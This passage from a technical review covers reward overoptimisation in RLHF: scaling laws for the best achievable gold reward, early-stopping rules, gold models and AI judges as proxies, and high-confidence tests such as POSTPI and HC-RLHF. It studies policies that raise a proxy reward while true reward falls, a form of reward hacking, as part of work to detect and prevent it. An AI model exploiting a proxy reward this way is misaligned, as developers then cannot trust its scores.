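Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the highest achievable gold score grows with the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain over the reference is at most

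σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL from the reference, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow 5.2σ. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%. The model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalise between similar responses.

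The measured peaks grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (R² of 0.990 and 0.992, respectively), but √(log M) fitted clearly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

This experiment, published in September 2026, measured best-of-N sampling and an approximation to the exact KL-penalised optimum, both built from 8,192 reference responses per prompt. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work, so their results describe how good the optimum can be at the best β or N, but not how a training run reaches it. They recommend a KL of about log(pM), which is at most 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons. That is not a stopping point for PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain.

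The checkpoint curves come from smaller models, with policies of at most 6.9 billion parameters. They are also too coarse to show a brief early dip like the one in the three-response example, where true reward fell for six steps before recovering.

### Stopping before the reward model converges

Training to convergence can harm reward models as well as policies. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. If it does, the loss keeps falling as C's score rises above A's, so the fitted gap grows without limit. For any finite β, the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward then always answers C, which gives it a true reward of 0, compared with 0.33 for a uniform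 reference policy.

Stopping reward model training early avoids this. Suppose A wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B, and all three scores start at zero. By direct calculation, gradient descent on the average loss with a step size of 1 learns the gap between A and B in about ten steps, but C's score doesn't overtake A's until about step 600. At step 100, the reward model still ranks A first. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for that reward model answers A 98% of the time.

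Zhu and colleagues propose a more systematic remedy, which gradually replaces the recorded choices with the reward model's own predicted probabilities during training. The model still learns the true win rates of pairs with many comparisons, but a pair with a single comparison has little effect on it.

### Early stopping with a guarantee

Stopping at the measured peak requires an estimate of true reward. A developer who has a limit on the proxy's error can instead use a stopping rule from Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

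The method represents a policy as a vector of how often it takes each action in each state. For a single prompt, with whole responses as actions, the entries are the response probabilities. The true and proxy rewards are vectors of the same length. After removing any part of them that cannot affect the ranking of policies, the method measures the proxy's error as the angle θ between them. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 90° they are uncorrelated.

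Training may continue from one policy to the next as long as

gain in proxy reward / distance between the policies ≥ sin θ × length of the proxy reward vector.

Theorem 1 proves that if this condition holds, no true reward within the angle θ can have fallen. If it fails, at least one such reward has fallen. The guarantee therefore covers every checkpoint up to the stopping point, and does not require convergence. (The inequality in the paper's pseudocode is reversed, but Corollary 1 states the rule correctly.)

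Suppose the reference policy is uniform over responses A, B and C, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. Training follows the steepest path, first removing A and then moving probability from B to C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward if A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| After the first stage | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
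| Converged | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With the average score removed, the proxy vector has length 0.71. The first stage gains 0.71 in proxy reward per unit of distance, and the second gains only 0.28, or 40% of the vector's length. If the developer knows only that θ is at most 30°, sin θ can be as large as 0.5, which is more than 40%, so the rule stops after the first stage. In the last column, where θ is 29°, stopping avoids a loss of 0.04, but if the proxy is exactly right, stopping gives up a gain of 0.15.

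The theorem also applies to comparisons between the converged policy and the reference. In this example, the converged policy is guaranteed to beat the reference for any θ up to 53°, so it can be overoptimised and still satisfy the definition of policy improvement.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 experiments without early stopping, and in none with it. However, training with the rule missed out on between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The guarantee no longer holds if θ is set too low, while setting it too high only makes training stop sooner.

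The rule does not scale to language models in this form, because the angle gives every possible response equal weight, including gibberish that no model would write. If the proxy scores of all roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses have a standard deviation of 1, the reward vector is about 3 × 10²³ long. Moving 10% of the probability to a response that scores 1 point higher raises the expected proxy score by 0.71 per unit of distance. The rule would allow this step only if sin θ were below about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, so it would in effect stop training immediately. A usable version would have to measure the proxy's error on responses the policies are likely to produce.

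### Policies that end below the reference

A policy that has fallen from its peak may still be better than the reference. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) compares trained policies directly with the reference in simulations that add random noise during training to protect privacy. The noise limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, but it also makes learning harder.

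Each policy's score is J, calculated as the true reward minus the KL penalty. The normalised gap is the policy's shortfall from the best possible J, divided by the most that any policy can gain over the reference. A value above 1 means the policy has a lower J than the reference. The table gives averages over 30 runs with 1,000 comparisons and β = 2. The last column is calculated from the other two.

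| Where training adds noise | Shortfall in J | Normalised gap | J relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only, followed by the exact tilt | 0.024 | 0.43 | +0.032 |
| Reward model and a PPO-like policy update | 0.059 | 1.06 | −0.003 |
| DPO | 0.270 | 4.80 | −0.214 |

On average, DPO with privacy noise ended well below the reference, and the PPO-like method slightly below it. Cho and Sun report that adding noise only to the reward model made policies underperform the reference substantially less often.

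A lower J does not necessarily mean a lower true reward, and here a KL of only 0.11 would be enough to explain DPO's deficit. The ranking also depends on β, since at β = 1 DPO and the reward-only method had nearly equal shortfalls of about 0.043.

At β = 0.5 with 100 comparisons, the reward-only method had a shortfall of 0.323, compared with 0.176 for DPO. If the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, it would be about 0.22 at this setting, so the reward-only method would also have ended below the reference. These simulations show that a trained policy can perform worse than its reference on average, but because noise was added, they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary RLHF.

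Cho and Sun also ran an experiment on a 2-billion-parameter language model, but it measured only how often each method ranked held-out pairs correctly. The reward-only method scored about 59%, and the two alternatives scored 52–53%. Ranking accuracy does not show whether the resulting policies beat the reference.

### How far a gold model or AI judge can stand in for people

In a gold-model experiment, the gold model produces the labels, so its score is the true reward. A fall in that score is overoptimisation within the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about where the peak would be if people judged the responses.

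The gold model and the proxy may share errors. Gao and colleagues mention the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. If both models gave longer answers an extra point while people liked them slightly less, the gold score would keep rising after people's ratings had started to fall, and the measured peak would come too late. AI judges carry the same risk. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO amplifies the preference for long answers in its training data, so a judge with that preference could favour an overoptimised checkpoint.

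A gold model also labels responses consistently, while people disagree with each other and with themselves. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Aouad and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random from a Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The peak still grew at roughly the predicted rate, though the fit was slightly worse. This tests the effect of random disagreement but not of systematic mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only looks correct. Gao and colleagues describe such mistakes as a further source of overoptimisation that their experiments don't capture.

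## Testing one candidate policy before accepting it

Checkpoint curves show how true reward usually changes during training, but a developer has to decide whether to use one particular policy. The developer can decide with an accept-or-reject test on data not used in training, and keep the initial policy if the test cannot rule out a decline in true reward. The test's guarantee applies to any policy, converged or not, but it is only as reliable as the judgements used in the test.

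### What POSTPI guarantees

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) proposes an algorithm called POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement). The user supplies preference comparisons, any initial policy and a confidence level 1 − δ. The probability that POSTPI returns a policy with a lower true reward than the initial one is then at most δ, even though the algorithm never observes the true reward. The paper supports this guarantee with theory and reports that POSTPI reliably met it in experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks.

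An algorithm that always returned the initial policy would also meet this guarantee, without any data or assumptions. If an algorithm sometimes changes the policy, its guarantee requires an assumption that links people's choices to the true reward, because if people consistently chose the worse response, the comparisons would support the wrong policy. The data must also contain information about the responses the new policy would give.

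The probability δ applies to the whole procedure before the test result is known, not to the chance that an accepted policy is worse than the initial policy. Suppose a poor training method produces 1,000 candidates, all slightly worse than the initial policy, and the test accepts 50 of them. The error rate is 5%, which satisfies the guarantee for δ = 0.05, even though all 50 accepted policies are worse.

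### The original test with observed rewards

The idea goes back to Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Their algorithm learns from recorded attempts at a task, each with a known reward:

1. Put one fifth of the attempts in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate, the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the test.
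3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches a required level, such as the initial policy's performance. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The candidate depends only on the training set, so the bound is valid regardless of how well the search worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the candidate could come from any method that learns from recorded data. The theorems about converged policies apply only if the optimiser succeeds, whereas here a failed optimisation produces a candidate that is likely to fail the test.

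The recorded attempts come from older policies, so step 3 has to estimate how the candidate would have done. It multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of the recorded actions divided by the older policy's. A few very large weights can dominate the average, so the strictest version of the test caps each weighted reward at a value c. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is

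mean − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)) − √(2 ln(2/δ) × variance/m),

where m is the number of test attempts, and the mean and variance are those of the capped values. Capping can only lower the mean, so it never makes the test too lenient.

Suppose a response earns a reward of 1, the old policy gives it 1% of the time, and the candidate always gives it, so its importance weight is 100. If the response appears in 10 of 1,000 test attempts, the bound at δ = 0.05 is negative for every choice of c, so the test rejects a perfect candidate. If it appears in 100 of 10,000 attempts, setting c to 100 gives a bound of 0.64, so the candidate passes if the required level is 0.5.

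If the old policy never gives the candidate's response, the candidate's estimated reward is zero, however good the response is. Because rewards cannot be negative on this scale, gaps in the data can make the test reject a good candidate but not accept a bad one. In direct preference optimisation, by contrast, responses missing from the data can gain probability without raising the loss.

Thomas and colleagues also tried two less strict bounds, one from Student's t-test and one from bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. Both usually need less data, but they rely on approximations, so their error rate can exceed δ. On Mountain Car, a standard task where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, the strict test never changed the policy with 50 attempts. It produced improvements with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could move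 from the initial policy. With 5,000 attempts, all three versions found an optimal policy. When the researchers reran the procedure as new data arrived, it wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car, compared with the 5% allowed, and never on a grid task or an advertising task.

Keeping the error rate low means rejecting some real improvements. The test still needed far less data than conservative policy iteration, an older method that guarantees improvement at every update. On the grid task, that method needed more attempts to make a single change than the whole experiment used.

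In these experiments, the required level was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and δ does not account for error in that estimate. If the estimate is too low, a policy worse than the initial one can pass even when the bound on the candidate is correct.

### Using comparisons instead of rewards

Preference data contain no rewards to average, which makes the test harder. The following example is an original illustration, and unlike POSTPI it collects fresh comparisons. For each new prompt, the candidate and the initial policy each write one response, and a person chooses between them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, the candidate's true win rate is, with 95% probability, at least

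recorded win rate − √(ln(20)/(2n)), for n comparisons.

A win rate above 50% does not show that the true reward has increased. Suppose the candidate's response is better by 1 in 90% of comparisons and worse by 10 in the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 66% of the time, but its average reward is 0.1 lower. The test therefore needs a limit on how much two responses to the same prompt can differ in reward. If the limit is 1, any win rate above 50.5% guarantees a higher average reward. The win rate must exceed 56.3% if the limit is 3, and 73.9% if it is 10.

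The table shows the result for a candidate that wins 58% of its recorded comparisons.

| Comparisons | Lower bound on win rate | Reward gaps of at most 1 | Reward gaps of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.8% | reject | reject |
| 1,000 | 54.1% | accept | reject |
| 10,000 | 56.8% | accept | accept |

Smaller improvements take much more data to confirm. With reward gaps of at most 1, a candidate that wins 58% of the time needs about 260 comparisons to pass, while one that wins 52% needs about 6,300.

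Testing a candidate policy is harder with an existing dataset, because the dataset may contain few of the candidate's likely responses. If the candidate always gives a response that appears in 1% of the comparisons, only 100 of 10,000 comparisons test it directly. A fitted reward model can also use the other comparisons, but the result then depends on whether the model generalises correctly.

### A test for language models

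*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same procedure to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses separate sets of human preferences to fit a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. Training maximises the reward subject to a limit on the average cost, with a safety margin to make the candidate more likely to pass the final test.

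In that test, the candidate responds to held-out prompts and the cost model scores the responses. The upper bound on the average cost is

mean cost + t × standard deviation/√m,

where m is the number of responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to a base model.

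The test uses new responses that the candidate generates, so it doesn't need importance weights, which are too unstable for long responses. The proof assumes that the average cost is approximately normally distributed and that prompts after release resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

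The guarantee also concerns the cost model's scores, which are a proxy and can be wrong about responses that the model's training data barely cover, as *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* notes. In the earlier example of a model with rare bad outputs, training raises the proxy reward by 0.59 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. With 100 prompts, a test based on the proxy would give a lower bound of 0.34 on the gain and accept the policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the trained policy's responses to the reference policy's only 36% of the time, so a test based on their choices would reject it.

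The limit is also hard to interpret. HC-RLHF fits the cost model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which does not determine the absolute level of the scores, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, adds terms to the loss that push harmful responses towards higher costs and harmless ones towards lower costs, but Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms. Testing the difference in cost between the candidate and the reference policy would avoid the problem, because the difference does not depend on the absolute level.

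In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit. This is reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, since a method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. But every candidate passed, so the trials do not show whether the test would reject a bad one. In a separate experiment with five cost limits and one run at each, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

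Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with HC-RLHF against its supervised fine-tuned version. On helpfulness, the HC-RLHF model won 87 of 100 comparisons, tied 2 and lost 11. If a tie counts as half a win, the Hoeffding bound gives a win rate of at least 76%. That would pass the test in the previous example even with reward gaps as large as 10, if GPT-4's preferences match people's and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

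### Testing several checkpoints

A developer who tests many checkpoints and keeps one that passes has many chances to accept a bad policy by luck. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy was at most 2δ over any number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ for k rounds. With 20 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, kδ is 1, so there is no guarantee. Thomas adds that the true limit may be lower, but the rounds share training data, so the usual formula for independent tests may not apply.

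The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of tests. For 20 checkpoints and an overall limit of 5%, each test uses δ = 0.0025. In the Hoeffding test, this exactly doubles the number of comparisons needed per checkpoint. Even with 1,000 checkpoints, each would need only 3.3 times as many comparisons as a single checkpoint tested alone. The total increases more because different checkpoints produce different responses, so each needs its own comparisons. Testing 20 checkpoints therefore takes 40 times as many comparisons as testing one.

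Choosing one checkpoint first, for example by its proxy reward or its score on a small validation set, and testing only that one on new data usually takes less data than testing several. A poor choice makes the test more likely to reject the checkpoint, but the guarantee still holds. Reusing the test data to choose the next candidate invalidates the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues still recommend a version that keeps old test data between rounds, because the larger test set allows tighter bounds. They expect the resulting bias to be small, but their proof doesn't cover it.

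Repeated tests can also give monotonic improvement with high probability. Suppose each test compares a new candidate with the last accepted policy on fresh data, and the tests split a total δ of 0.05. Then, with 95% probability, no accepted change lowers the true reward. Unlike the trust-region bounds, this guarantee doesn't limit the size of each update, and it holds even if the checkpoints between accepted policies are worse.

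Other methods correct for selection more efficiently. *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise when shortlisting policies to limit how closely the shortlist can fit the data, then adjusts the lower bounds for the selection. If no policy passes, it returns the baseline. *CSPI-MT* (2024) chooses which candidates to test by weighing their estimated improvement against their chance of passing. Its candidates passed more often and achieved larger improvements than those from an earlier approach that rescaled the lower bounds. *StepCOPS* (2026) applies simultaneous bounds to language models, so a developer can pick the policy with the best average score among those whose worst responses meet a minimum standard. Its theorem covers the statistical bounds but not whether the automated judges agree with people.

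Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, show that importance weights can work for text in one special case, best-of-N sampling from the reference model. If no two responses have the same score, and each has a very small probability, the weight of a response is approximately N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of reference responses that score lower. No weight exceeds N. With N = 4, a median response has a weight of 0.5 and the top response a weight of 4. Developers can estimate F by sampling, even if the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities.

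The method calculates lower bounds on the improvement in true reward for several values of N in best-of-N sampling at once and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it keeps N = 1, which is the reference policy. The test must measure true reward from real outcomes, such as whether a maths answer is correct or how a user rated a response, but one outcome per prompt is enough. On grade-school maths problems, the score of the selected response kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell, so the score alone could not have identified the best N. The guarantee that the chosen policy is no worse than the reference policy is asymptotic, so the error rate may be higher than stated on small datasets.
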